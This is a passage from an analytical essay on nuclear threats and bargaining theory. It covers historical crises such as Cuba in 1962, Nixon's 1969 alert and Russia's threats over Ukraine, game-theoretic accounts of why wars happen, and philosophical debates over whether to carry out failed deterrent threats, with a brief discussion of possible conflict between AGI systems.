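With only ten threats, reclassifying one changes the success rate by ten percentage points, and the classifications are open to argument. In 1969, after border clashes with China, the Soviet Union pressed it to negotiate and hinted at nuclear strikes. China agreed to talks. Downes and Glaser count this as a success, but Sechser and Fuhrmann's main list counts it as a failure because China complied only after some fighting. Bell and Macdonald argue in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) that nuclear crises don't all work in the same way, so results would be expected to vary with the cases a researcher picks. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, describes the statistical results as conflicting. In the continuing policy debate, the Stimson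 Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) maintains that nuclear superiority gives a state no coercive leverage.

### Cuba, October 1962

Even the Cuban missile crisis, the best-known success, is hard to classify. At the roundtable, Beardsley used it to show that a finding may depend on which state the researcher labels the challenger. The United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, but the Soviet Union had started the dispute by putting them there. Downes and Glaser conclude that both sides achieved something.

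An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. President Kennedy considered an air strike and an invasion, but chose a naval blockade and announced it on television on 22 October. He said the United States would treat any missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, and would retaliate fully. Two days later, American bombers and missiles went to the highest level of alert short of war.

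The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found from records of the Soviet leadership's meetings that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told his colleagues on 25 October he was willing to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. He then asked for the removal of American missiles from Turkey as well. On 28 October, after Kennedy had made the promise on Cuba publicly and the one on Turkey privately, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet missiles would leave Cuba.

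The two leaders chose all of these steps, but they did not control everything their forces did. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without asking Moscow, killing its pilot. Kennedy decided not to retaliate. Another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles went to escort it home.

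On the same day, American destroyers were hunting a Soviet submarine, B-59, and dropping small practice charges to signal that it should surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but the crew apparently never received the message. They were short of air and battery power, and could not reach Moscow. They also had a nuclear torpedo, which the Americans didn't know about. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought a war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. In Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling on B-59, helped calm Savitsky. Arkhipov himself described a different danger, which came after the submarine had surfaced and American aircraft flew low over it, firing their guns. Some other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky ever came close to firing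 the torpedo.

Much of the danger in the Cuban missile crisis did nothing to help either side's bargaining, even though the crisis is often given as an example of successful brinkmanship. Khrushchev was willing to trade two days before the worst incidents, although the incidents may have hurried him at the end. Neither leader knew what was happening on the Soviet submarine B-59, so it can't have persuaded either of them to concede. Kennedy also underestimated the risk of the invasion he was considering, because he didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons to use against it.

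It is also unclear how much the American nuclear threat contributed. The United States had far more warheads, as Kroenig's theory requires, but it also had enough conventional forces near Cuba to overrun the island, and it offered concessions. In 1982, six of Kennedy's advisers wrote that conventional superiority in the area had been a critical factor and nuclear superiority had not. But they wrote this 20 years after the crisis, when some of them were publicly arguing for less reliance on nuclear weapons.

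### The secret alert of October 1969

President Nixon came closer to testing a nuclear signal on its own. He wanted the Soviet Union to press its ally, North Vietnam, to accept a settlement of the war. His government had warned both countries that it would take severe measures if there was no progress by 1 November 1969. By early October, Nixon had postponed the bombing campaign that was supposed to follow the deadline. He ordered a worldwide nuclear alert instead.

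The alert began on 13 October. Its planners chose measures that Soviet intelligence would notice but the American public would not, such as keeping more bombers ready for take-off and restricting radio traffic. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger did not tell most commanders what the alert was for. From 27 October, B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols over the far north, and the alert stopped at the end of the month.

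Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), and William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball, in *Nixon's Nuclear Specter* (2015), looked for the alert's effects. The Soviets probably noticed it, but neither study found evidence that they put new pressure on North Vietnam. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, met Nixon on 20 October and reported to Moscow that the president seemed unable to control his feelings about Vietnam. Nixon may therefore have seemed unstable, as the madman theory recommends, without gaining anything. The deadline passed, he did not attack, and the war went on. Many Soviet records remain closed, so the alert may have had some private effect on Moscow, but it did not change what North Vietnam did.

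One likely reason is that the Soviets couldn't tell what the alert was about. They were in a dispute with China, and talks between the two countries opened in Beijing on the day Dobrynin saw Nixon. A Soviet analyst could easily have connected the alert with that dispute. China had received a clear demand from a neighbour with a large army on its border, while the Soviets had to work out the American demand for themselves. Even if they understood it, they had limited influence over North Vietnam's leaders, who cared far more about the war than Moscow did.

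The alert could also have caused an accident. Sagan and Suri found an official report of unsafe flying conditions among the nuclear-armed bombers. Nixon had created some of the risk that brinkmanship requires, but the Soviets did not know about that risk.

### Threatening in public

Nixon could abandon the alert without embarrassment because he had kept it secret. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders make threats more credible by making them in public, because voters or colleagues may punish a leader who then backs down. Fearon called this penalty an *audience cost*. In his model, two states confront each other in public, and each can attack, back down or wait. The longer a state waits, the more its leader will lose at home by backing down, until he would rather fight. If the other state sees that he is close to that point, it has a reason to back down. Fearon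 expected democracies to benefit most, because their voters can remove a leader.

An audience cost works like the penalty for backing down in the earlier threat game. No election defeat is as bad as a nuclear war, so audience costs can't make a leader willing to take a step that is certain to start a nuclear war, but they might make him willing to take one that carries a small risk of it.

Michael Tomz (2007) tested the idea by describing an imaginary crisis to more than a thousand American adults. One country had invaded its neighbour. Some respondents read that the president stayed out, and others that he threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invader succeeded either way, so any difference between the groups came from the empty threat. Disapproval of the president was 33 per cent when he stayed out and 49 per cent when he made the threat. It was greater if he had gone further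 before backing down, for example by moving forces.

This shows that Americans dislike empty threats, at least in a survey. It doesn't show that leaders fear the penalty or that foreign governments take it into account. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) looked at crises since 1945 and concluded that leaders usually avoid clear public threats because they want to keep their options open. They also found that the public cared more about whether the policy was good than about whether the leader had kept his word. Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen crises in which a democracy faced a non-democracy, and found little evidence that audience costs had been crucial in any of them.

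Fearon's theory could be right even if voters have rarely punished leaders for abandoning threats, because leaders who fear the penalty will seldom make threats they might have to abandon. Trachtenberg's evidence is more damaging because he also looked at what the governments thought they were doing. If the mechanism worked, we would expect officials on the other side to have discussed whether the democratic leader could back down without being punished by voters, and they rarely did.

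Kennedy felt bound by his public warning to the Soviet Union in September 1962 against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned of the missiles, he told his advisers he should have said "we don't care". But the danger he mentioned then was that the Soviets would become bolder if he did nothing, which is a fear about reputation abroad. Domestic opinion mattered more clearly to his concession on the missiles in Turkey. He insisted on keeping it secret, so it did him no political harm.

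### Russian threats during the war in Ukraine

Russia has made many of its threats in public. On the day of the invasion in February 2022, President Putin warned that outsiders who interfered would face consequences greater than any in their history. In September, as he prepared to annex four Ukrainian regions, he said that Russia would use all its means to defend its territory and that this was not a bluff. In *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, Perkovich (2026) writes that when Russia faced a heavy defeat around Kherson that autumn, nuclear risk became more prominent than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. He cites a 257-page index of Russian nuclear statements and foreign responses through June 2023, compiled by researchers at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs.

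Whether the threats worked depends on what Russia wanted from them. They did not make Ukraine stop fighting for the annexed regions. Ukrainian troops entered the town of Lyman the day after Putin signed the annexation treaties, and Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in November without using a nuclear weapon. This seems to fit Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding that a nuclear state can't compel a determined opponent to give up territory.

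The threats may have worked better as deterrence. No NATO government openly sent troops to fight, and President Biden often said he wanted to avoid a third world war. But NATO governments might have stayed out of the fighting even if Putin had never mentioned nuclear weapons, since they already knew Russia had them.

The effect on weapons deliveries is harder to judge. Western governments hesitated over longer-range rockets, tanks and fighter aircraft, and then supplied them. In November 2024, the United States let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia. Fear of escalation probably caused some of the delay, but so did small stockpiles, training and arguments among allies. Russia's threats failed to stop the deliveries but may have helped slow them down, and a few months can matter a great deal to an army short of weapons. Nobody can count the kinds of help that officials never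 proposed because they assumed the answer would be no.

Western governments made threats of their own. In September 2022, the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that Russia would suffer catastrophic consequences if it used nuclear weapons. Russia didn't use them, but this is little evidence that the warning worked unless Russia was seriously considering their use. The journalist Bob Woodward reported in 2024 that American intelligence had at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent. If that estimate was right, the warning may have mattered a great deal. In their 2024 draft, Downes and Glaser still judge the dangers of nuclear compellence in Ukraine and Taiwan to be significant, despite Russia's failures.

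### Nine threats and no nuclear war

Downes and Glaser list ten nuclear threats, including one against Japan by a country that was already using the bomb. The other nine did not lead to nuclear war, but nine is far fewer than the 50 crises imagined earlier. Even if each threat had carried a 28 per cent risk of nuclear war, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance that none of the nine led to it.

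Even a much lower risk would make such threats a bad idea. Suppose a threat succeeds 30 per cent of the time, as on their list, and success is worth 10 to the threatener. The average gain is 3. If a nuclear war would be a loss of 1,000 on the same scale, any risk above 0.3 per cent makes the average loss larger than the average gain. To show with reasonable confidence that the risk was below 0.3 per cent, researchers would need about 1,000 threats without a nuclear war. They can run that many simulated crises, including ones played by AI systems, but the players lose nothing if a simulated war starts.

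Near misses are more informative than a count of crises survived, because investigators can find out which safeguards were missing. The submarine B-59 went into a crisis with a nuclear torpedo, no contact with Moscow and no knowledge of the signals the Americans were using. This is good evidence that leaders had less control than they believed, but much weaker evidence about how close the world came to nuclear war. Arkhipov may have prevented one, or Savitsky may have been ready to calm down anyway, and people who were there disagreed about which was true.

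## Why would parties with so much to lose fail to reach an agreement?

A war destroys things that both sides value, so both would usually do better to agree to its likely result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops them. He set aside irrational leaders and leaders who leave the costs of war to soldiers and citizens, because he wanted to know whether war could happen without either.

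In James Fearon's example, two parties are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose the first party would win with probability p, and war would cost the two parties c₁ and c₂ as fractions of the prize. Both then prefer peace if the first party's share lies between p − c₁ and p + c₂. This range is c₁ + c₂ wide, so the more destructive a war would be, the more deals both parties would prefer to it.

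This makes some popular explanations insufficient. Each side's belief that it would gain more from war than it would lose doesn't explain why they fight, because in the example both expect to gain $30 and still prefer an even split. The lack of a world government to prevent war doesn't explain why the parties choose something so destructive.

Fearon found three plausible explanations. The parties may have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it. They may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Or they may be unable to divide what they are fighting over, although he doubted this was often the real obstacle.

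### Deals that would not last

Suppose two states share an income of 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the winner the remaining 80. This year each state has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 40 a year to each, and both would rather split the income equally for ever. But one state is growing, and from next year it will have an 80 per cent chance of winning. War will then be worth 64 a year to it, so it will accept no less, which leaves at most 36 for the other.

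The declining state can get 40 a year on average by fighting now. If the rising state offers it the entire income this year to keep the peace, the declining state gains 60 once and loses 4 in every later year, compared with fighting. A state that cares equally about each year and looks more than 15 years ahead will attack. The rising state would gladly promise to keep the split equal, but nobody can enforce that promise. Fearon points out that the declining state goes to war to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

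Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculated how large a shift in power must be to cause war. If war destroys a fraction d of the income and the states are very patient, they fight when the chance of victory shifts by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the income, the threshold is 25 percentage points. The shift in the example is 30 points, which is above that threshold.

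Powell found the same problem where attacking first is an advantage. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the opponent. If the first to attack has an 80 per cent chance of winning a prize of 100, and each side loses 20 by fighting, each can expect 60 from attacking first. No division of 100 gives both of them 60. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but could each shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim can't retaliate later. Fearon doubted that this temptation had often caused a war by itself, since even in 1914 leaders worried about striking first only late in the crisis.

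A concession can also shift power. In 1939, Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. According to Powell, Fearon later showed that if each small concession changes the military balance only slightly, the weaker side does better to give way little by little than to fight. War becomes likely when one small piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, changes the balance a lot.

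Powell also argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. If two states both want a holy site and can't share it, they could avoid the destruction of a war by tossing a coin weighted to match their chances of winning one. But the loser of the toss could still start a war, and would often have good reason to.

### Gambling on a weak opponent

Now suppose a deal would hold, but one party doesn't know how much a war would hurt the other. The prize is worth 100, each party would win a war half the time, and the first party makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. War would do damage worth 20 to the first party. The damage to the second party would be 20 with probability q and 5 otherwise, and only the second party knows which.

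War is worth 45 to a second party with low costs and 30 to one with high costs. If the first party demands 55, it leaves 45, which either would accept. If it demands 70, it leaves 30, which only a party with high costs would accept. The larger demand gains the first party 15 if it succeeds. If it fails, the first party gets 30 from a war instead of the 55 it could have had safely, a loss of 25. If q is the probability that the second party has high costs, the gamble is worth taking when 15q is greater than 25(1 − q), or q is above 0.625. At q = 0.8, the first party demands 70 and war follows 20 per cent of the time, even though neither side has made a mistake.

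The first party can't find out how much a war would hurt the second by asking, because a party that would be hurt badly would claim otherwise. To show convincingly that a war would hurt it little, the second party has to do something that a more vulnerable party would be afraid to do, such as mobilising its army, and such actions can themselves start a war.

Fearon's main example is July 1914. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders paid little attention to the warning because they expected Russia to bluff. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how strongly he supported Austria because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning, and by then it was harder for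 Germany and Austria to back down.

In the numerical case, a mediator could prevent war by proposing an even split, which the second party would accept whatever its costs of war. Baliga and Sjöström explain in *Causes of War* (2024) that this works because both sides know the balance of power. If one side has private information about its *strength*, there may be no split that both sides will accept.

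Suppose two parties dispute a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 5. One party knows whether its chance of winning is 80 per cent or 20 per cent, while its opponent thinks the two equally likely. If the party is strong, it will accept no less than 75. A weak party could copy whatever a strong one said, so any procedure that always avoided war would have to give the party the same share whether it was strong or weak. The opponent would then get at most 25, but it could expect 45 from fighting. If war cost each side at least 15, a fixed split could satisfy both sides.

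Japan and Russia disagreed in this way before their war of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance. Japan had much better intelligence, but it could not reveal its plan for winning without making the plan less likely to work. Fearon admitted, however, that he knew of no clear case in which a leader took an opponent's firmness as a sign of military strength, which the theory predicts should happen. Leaders may disagree about strength because they reason badly, rather than because they have different private information.

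Powell thought scholars relied too much on private information. More than half of the civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually knew each other's abilities well. Britain also became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Another critique, *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but don't determine when it happens. In the numerical case, war depends on whether the first party faces an opponent with low costs, which neither that party nor an outside observer could know.

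### Do higher stakes bring peace?

Suppose we make the war more destructive, so that it costs the first party 45 and the second either 45 or 30. The safe demand is now 80 and the risky one 95. The risky demand still gains 15 if it succeeds, but the first party now loses 75 instead of 25 if the second refuses. The gamble is worthwhile only if q is above about 0.83. At q = 0.8, the first party makes the safe demand and there is no war. The second party is worse off than before, because it is left with only 20.

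But this change raised the costs without making the first party less certain about them, since the second party's two possible costs are still 15 apart. If we instead double all the original costs, the first party would lose 40 and the second either 40 or 10. The risky demand then gains the first party 30 if accepted and loses it 50 if refused, so the threshold is 0.625 again. At q = 0.8, war still follows 20 per cent of the time, and it is twice as destructive. Since no government has experienced an all-out nuclear war, we might expect a government's uncertainty about what an opponent would endure to grow with the size of the disaster.

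Fearon also measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize. If a government's survival depends on the outcome of a dispute, both are very large, and the costs may be no higher relative to the prize than in a small war over a province.

When war would do far more damage than the prize is worth, almost any opponent would give up the whole prize to avoid it, so each side is tempted to demand everything. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war would cost each side 1,000, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the other side is a fanatic who doesn't mind the damage and will fight rather than accept less than half. Compared with an even split, demanding everything gains 50 if the other side is not a fanatic and loses 1,000 if it is. The expected gain is 49.5 and the expected loss is 10, so a party would accept the 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. It would settle for an even split only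 if it thought the chance of facing a fanatic was above about 5 per cent.

The prospect of greater destruction helps more with commitment problems. In Powell's model of shifting power, if war destroys at least half of what the states are dividing, no shift is large enough to make the declining state attack. But this assumes war is equally destructive whenever it happens. A state may prefer to fight now if its rival will soon have weapons that would make a later war much worse.

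Keeping the peace can also be expensive. Powell quotes a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter an attack but worried about the cost of doing so indefinitely. If the burden became too great, he wrote, the country would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at "the most propitious moment". The United States did not attack, but Powell uses the letter to show that a state may prefer war if trying to eliminate a rival would cost less than deterring it indefinitely.

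### Pretending to be obstinate

The mere possibility of a fanatic like the one in the last example can affect the bargaining. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) studies parties who each have a small chance of being obstinate, meaning that they always demand a fixed share and never accept less. An ordinary party can gain by making the same demand and refusing to move, because its opponent can't be sure it is pretending. If both do this, each waits for the other to give in. The longer a party holds out, the more likely it seems that it really is obstinate.

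Suppose two parties each demand 60 out of 100, and each thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other will never take less. A party that gives in gets 40, and a party that outlasts the other gets 60. Abreu and Gul assume that the parties lose by waiting because they are impatient, but the same reasoning applies if waiting is dangerous. If each month of deadlock carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would leave both with nothing, a party that waits another month loses about 0.4 on average (1 per cent of the 40 it could have had by giving in). It would gain 20 if the other party gave in, so waiting is worthwhile only if there is at least a 2 per cent chance of that happening that month.

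In equilibrium, each ordinary party gives in at this rate, so the other gains nothing by waiting longer or giving in sooner. Each month, there is a 1 per cent chance of disaster and about a 4 per cent chance that one of them gives in. About one dispute in five ends in disaster, although nearly all the parties are only pretending.

If each party lost a further 1,000 in the disaster, they would give in much faster, and only about one dispute in a hundred would end in disaster. But each party would still expect to get 40, the amount it could have by giving in at once, so together they would still lose an average of 20 out of 100. The disaster would become rarer only in proportion to how much worse it became for the two parties. Outsiders would be worse off if the damage to them grew faster than the risk fell.

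This example is especially wasteful because the demands are fixed and the parties are evenly matched. Abreu and Gul found that when the parties can choose which of many obstinate demands to imitate, delay and waste disappear as the chance of real obstinacy approaches zero, so a little doubt about an opponent doesn't have to cause a long deadlock. More patient parties get larger shares, and two equally patient parties split almost evenly.

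Real people may not settle so easily. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the theory in a laboratory and found that people did imitate obstinate bargainers. Participants made aggressive demands more often than the theory predicts, and took longer to agree. However, they were bargaining under laboratory rules and were not risking a catastrophe.

### Proving what you would do

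If private information causes conflict, the parties might avoid conflict by giving each other proof of their strength. In the best case, everyone does this voluntarily. The strongest party proves its strength so that others will give way. The next strongest then has a reason to do the same, because silence now suggests that it is weaker than it is. This continues until only the weakest party has nothing to gain from proving its strength. Economists call this *unravelling*.

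Unravelling can fail when the other side would use the information to take everything it could. In the earlier case, a second party with low costs gets 45 from a war. If it proved that its costs were low, the first party would demand 55 and leave it with the same 45. It therefore gains nothing by proving this, even though doing so would prevent a war and save the first party from a loss. A second party with high costs would rather keep its costs secret, because the first party might then make the safe demand.

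*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines bargaining of this kind, in which a party would be worse off if the other side knew everything about it. Under fairly general conditions, a party that can choose what to prove may do almost as well as one that could commit in advance to a rule about what to reveal. But in other equilibria it does worse than if it had no proof to offer.

Disclosure can also be dangerous, because proof of strength may reveal a weakness or a military secret. One remedy is *conditional disclosure*, in which a party reveals its information only if the other has committed to a particular settlement and to not using the information against it. For example, two sides could agree to settle a dispute by lottery and bind themselves to accept the result. They would then reveal their military strength so that each side's odds in the lottery could match its chance of winning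 a war. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton showed in 2022 that when parties can make such disclosures and commitments, there is always an equilibrium in which nothing is wasted.

Governments can seldom do this, because they can't easily prove that they have revealed everything or bind themselves to forget what they have learned. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, could do better. Two AI systems might copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would then report only what the systems needed to know to reach a deal. The essay is part of the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022).

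Clifton gives several reasons why such systems might still fight. They might gain the ability to start a destructive conflict before they could inspect each other or design more transparent successors. A system that spent time making itself transparent might fall behind a rival that didn't. And if a system's willingness to fight depended on very complicated calculations, its opponent might have to run simulations that require a lot of computation to discover it. These are arguments about what could happen, not estimates of how likely it is.

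Some systems might also have goals that make conflict less bad for them. If each side would lose 20 in a war, but one side valued each unit of harm to the other at half a unit, that side would count the war as a loss of only 10. That would leave fewer deals that both sides prefer to war. Clifton suggests that training could produce such spite if it rewarded systems for doing better than their opponents instead of for doing well.

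Even with better disclosure, the parties could also make incompatible commitments if each had to commit before knowing what the other had done. Perfect commitment and disclosure could remove the problems that Fearon described, but a partial improvement might make things worse. If threats became somewhat more credible, parties might make more of them, and Clifton warns that the total losses from carrying them out could rise.

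## Is it rational, or right, to carry out a threat that has failed?

Some philosophers reject the assumption in the opening threat game that a rational party will back down when its threat fails, unless something binds it. They argue that a party that knows it will back down can't make a sincere threat, and may lose a great deal as a result.

Suppose a country has a rival that may attack it, causing a loss of 100. If the country makes no sincere threat to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 20 per cent, so its expected loss is 20. If it sincerely intends to retaliate and the rival can tell, the chance falls to 2 per cent. Retaliating would raise the country's total loss to 150, perhaps because of fallout or further fighting, so its expected loss is 3. Before any attack, the country is therefore much better off with the sincere threat. But if the rival attacks anyway, retaliating would add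 50 to the country's loss and gain it nothing.

The country would do even better with a perfect bluff, which would reduce its expected loss to 2. But if the rival saw through the bluff, the chance of attack would return to 20 per cent, so bluffing is better than sincerity only if the chance of discovery is below about one in 18. The philosophers' problem arises when a country can't keep the chance of discovery that low.

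### Right to intend, wrong to do

Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes a *special deterrent situation*. To prevent a terrible and unjust attack, a defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people in return, and this intention would very probably deter the attacker. The retaliation would do at most roughly as much harm as the attack. But if the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

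Kavka then assumed that when an enormous amount of harm and injustice is at stake, we should do whatever has the best expected results, provided this involves at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He added this condition so that people who think it is always wrong to deliberately kill innocent people could accept the assumption too.

Forming the intention to retaliate meets this test, because it will probably prevent the attack and the defender will probably never have to act on it. It can therefore be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts the common belief that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. If a man resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult, we think badly of him even if the insult never comes. Kavka replied that most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, whereas a deterrent intention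 also affects what someone else does. A defender can form one without any wish to retaliate.

Kavka drew two further conclusions that he found harder to accept. The first is that a rational and morally good defender, unlike a vengeful one, can't form the intention to retaliate, because he knows he would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. So in some situations being good prevents someone from doing the right thing. The second is that a good person in this position ought to try to become worse, for example through re-education that would leave him caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Someone already vengeful enough to deter the attack ought not to reform.

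Kavka argued that the good person could try to corrupt himself and bluff in case he failed. Bluffing alone might seem easier, but if the attack would be disastrous enough, even a small improvement in the chance of preventing it would justify attempting the corruption as well. Kavka admitted that he saw no entirely satisfactory way out of these paradoxes.

The argument is weaker when retaliation could be an existential catastrophe. Suppose that retaliation in the illustration would also do 100 units of harm to people in other countries. At a 2 per cent chance of attack, this adds 2 to the expected loss, which is still only 5. But if the harm to them would exceed 850, the threat does more expected harm than it prevents. Kavka's example is a superpower whose retaliation might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. Unless the first attack would be almost as bad for everyone, such a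 threat seems to violate his condition that the two harms be roughly equal.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a similar problem without war or innocent victims. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your bank account by morning. You are then free to change your mind and not drink it.

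Once the money has arrived or failed to arrive, you will have no reason to drink the toxin. You know this at midnight, so it's hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink it. You can't plan to form the intention and then drop it, because someone who plans to change his mind doesn't have the intention. Hiring a hitman to kill you if you didn't drink would solve the problem, but the contract forbids outside incentives, hypnosis and other tricks.

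Kavka concluded that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act, rather than a command we can give ourselves at will. An offer of a million dollars gives you a reason to want the intention but no reason to drink the toxin, just as an offer of money to believe that the earth is flat would give you no evidence that it is. Similarly, the intention to retaliate would reduce the threatened country's expected loss by 17, but this gives it no reason to retaliate after an attack.

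### Gauthier's case for following through

David Gauthier, another philosopher, thought that a rational person could win the million and would then drink the toxin. In a 1984 essay on deterrence, he argued that if it is rational to form an intention, it is also rational to act on it when the expected situation arises. On this view, the threatened country can simply decide to retaliate if attacked. If the attack comes, it retaliates because doing so is part of the best plan it could have adopted.

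He gave his reasons more fully in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994). One farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's will be ready the week after. Each would gain if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about his neighbour or his reputation. If he always does whatever is best for him from then on, he will take the neighbour's help and give none back. The neighbour knows this, so both harvest alone.

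Most economists would call this unfortunate but rational. Gauthier thought they were mistaken about what rationality requires. The farmer wants his life to go as well as possible, and he would do better if he could give a sincere assurance and keep it. A method of deciding that prevents him from doing this serves his aim badly, so Gauthier saw no reason to call it rational.

Gauthier made the same argument about the toxin. Suppose the billionaire would accept it as proof of your intention if you spent the night strapped to a couch, with a time lock set to release the toxin into your mouth in the morning. Most people would agree that this was worth doing for a million dollars. Gauthier asked why it should then be irrational to decide to drink the toxin, which would spare you the miserable night. But this assumes that you *can* decide to drink it without the straps, which Kavka denied.

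By 1994, Gauthier no longer thought his argument justified all threats. He now asked whether an agent that kept its commitment would be better off than if it had never made one. The farmer who returns his neighbour's help passes this test, and so does the person who drinks the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. A country that retaliates after a failed threat doesn't pass, because it loses 150 when it would have lost at most 100 without the threat. If the country is rational and knows this in advance, it can't sincerely make the threat.

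Gauthier allowed an exception for a general policy of making threats. Suppose a firm threatens its competitors 100 times, gains 10 from each of the 95 threats that work, and loses 50 by carrying out each of the other five. It gains 950 and loses 250, so even while carrying out a failed threat, it is better off than if it had never adopted the policy. But this reasoning can't justify what Gauthier called an "apocalyptic" threat, because no number of earlier successes could make up for utter disaster. He concluded that a rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat, even if it would have been the agent's best chance of avoiding serious harm.

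Gauthier's earlier view still has some merit, because it judges the plan by what the country could know when it adopted the plan. An *updateless agent*, which follows the policy that looked best before it received its present information, would still retaliate. He later objected that a country that has been attacked has learned that its threat failed, and would have to ignore this to keep treating the plan as a good one.

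### Making oneself irrational

Derek Parfit agreed with Gauthier that a disposition to carry out threats can be useful, but denied that this makes it rational to carry them out. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. The robber sees that threats no longer work on him, so there is no point in hurting the children. Taking the drug was rational, but if the man then cheerfully invites the robber to shoot, he is still acting irrationally.

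In another of Parfit's examples, two people live on an island. One has a bomb that would kill them both, and he always carries out his threats, so the other has to work for him. The worker could gain by becoming someone who ignores threats, since the bomber would then have no reason to make them. But suppose the worker does this and the bomber threatens him anyway. On Gauthier's original view, it would be rational for the worker to ignore the threat and die. Parfit thought that ignoring it would plainly be irrational, even though the worker had been right to risk becoming that kind of person.

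Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, says that Gauthier wants us to aim to benefit ourselves through our dispositions instead of our acts. Their main disagreement is whether the benefits of a disposition can justify the acts that follow from it. Benefits don't justify beliefs in this way. If a false belief would make someone happier, he may have a reason to acquire it, but it is still false. Gauthier thought acts were different. Beliefs can be judged by whether they are true, even when they aren't useful, but he thought acts could be judged only by how well the agent's way of deciding serves his aim. He also thought it odd that, on Parfit's view, rational people must sometimes work around their own rationality.

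Gauthier's argument is most persuasive when keeping a commitment completes a good bargain, as it does for the farmer, and much less so after a threat has failed, because the disposition is by then no longer doing any good. Parfit's view easily explains this difference, and Gauthier's change of mind suggests that he took it seriously.

### Would anyone know that retaliation was useless?

In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), David Lewis sided with Kavka against Gauthier. He saw no contradiction in approving of the intention to retaliate and condemning the retaliation, because forming an intention and carrying it out are different acts. He took a similar view of the people in missile fields and submarines. If they had made themselves ready to commit a pointless massacre because that was the best way to protect their country, they would be benefactors in one respect and monstrous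 in another, and Lewis didn't think we needed a single verdict on them.

But he also thought that the paradox had nothing to do with American nuclear policy, because it depends on the defender knowing that retaliation would be useless. After a large attack, a president would have only a rough idea of what the enemy had destroyed, what it had left to fire, and how many people would survive the aftermath. A counterattack might destroy some of the enemy's remaining weapons or help stop the war. It might also provoke another attack, or come too late to save anything.

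In the illustration, suppose the enemy might attack again and cause a further loss of 200. Retaliating would mean a loss of 50 for the country, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a second attack by more than 25 percentage points. A president might or might not reasonably believe that it would. Lewis thought leaders should intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it seemed right at the time. The intention and the act would then both be right, and there would be no paradox.

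This works only if such a limited intention deters. Lewis was confident that it would, because even a strike aimed only at missiles would do terrible damage, and the enemy couldn't count on angry American leaders to be so restrained. He argued that a far smaller arsenal had been enough to deter Stalin, but we don't know that Stalin would otherwise have attacked.

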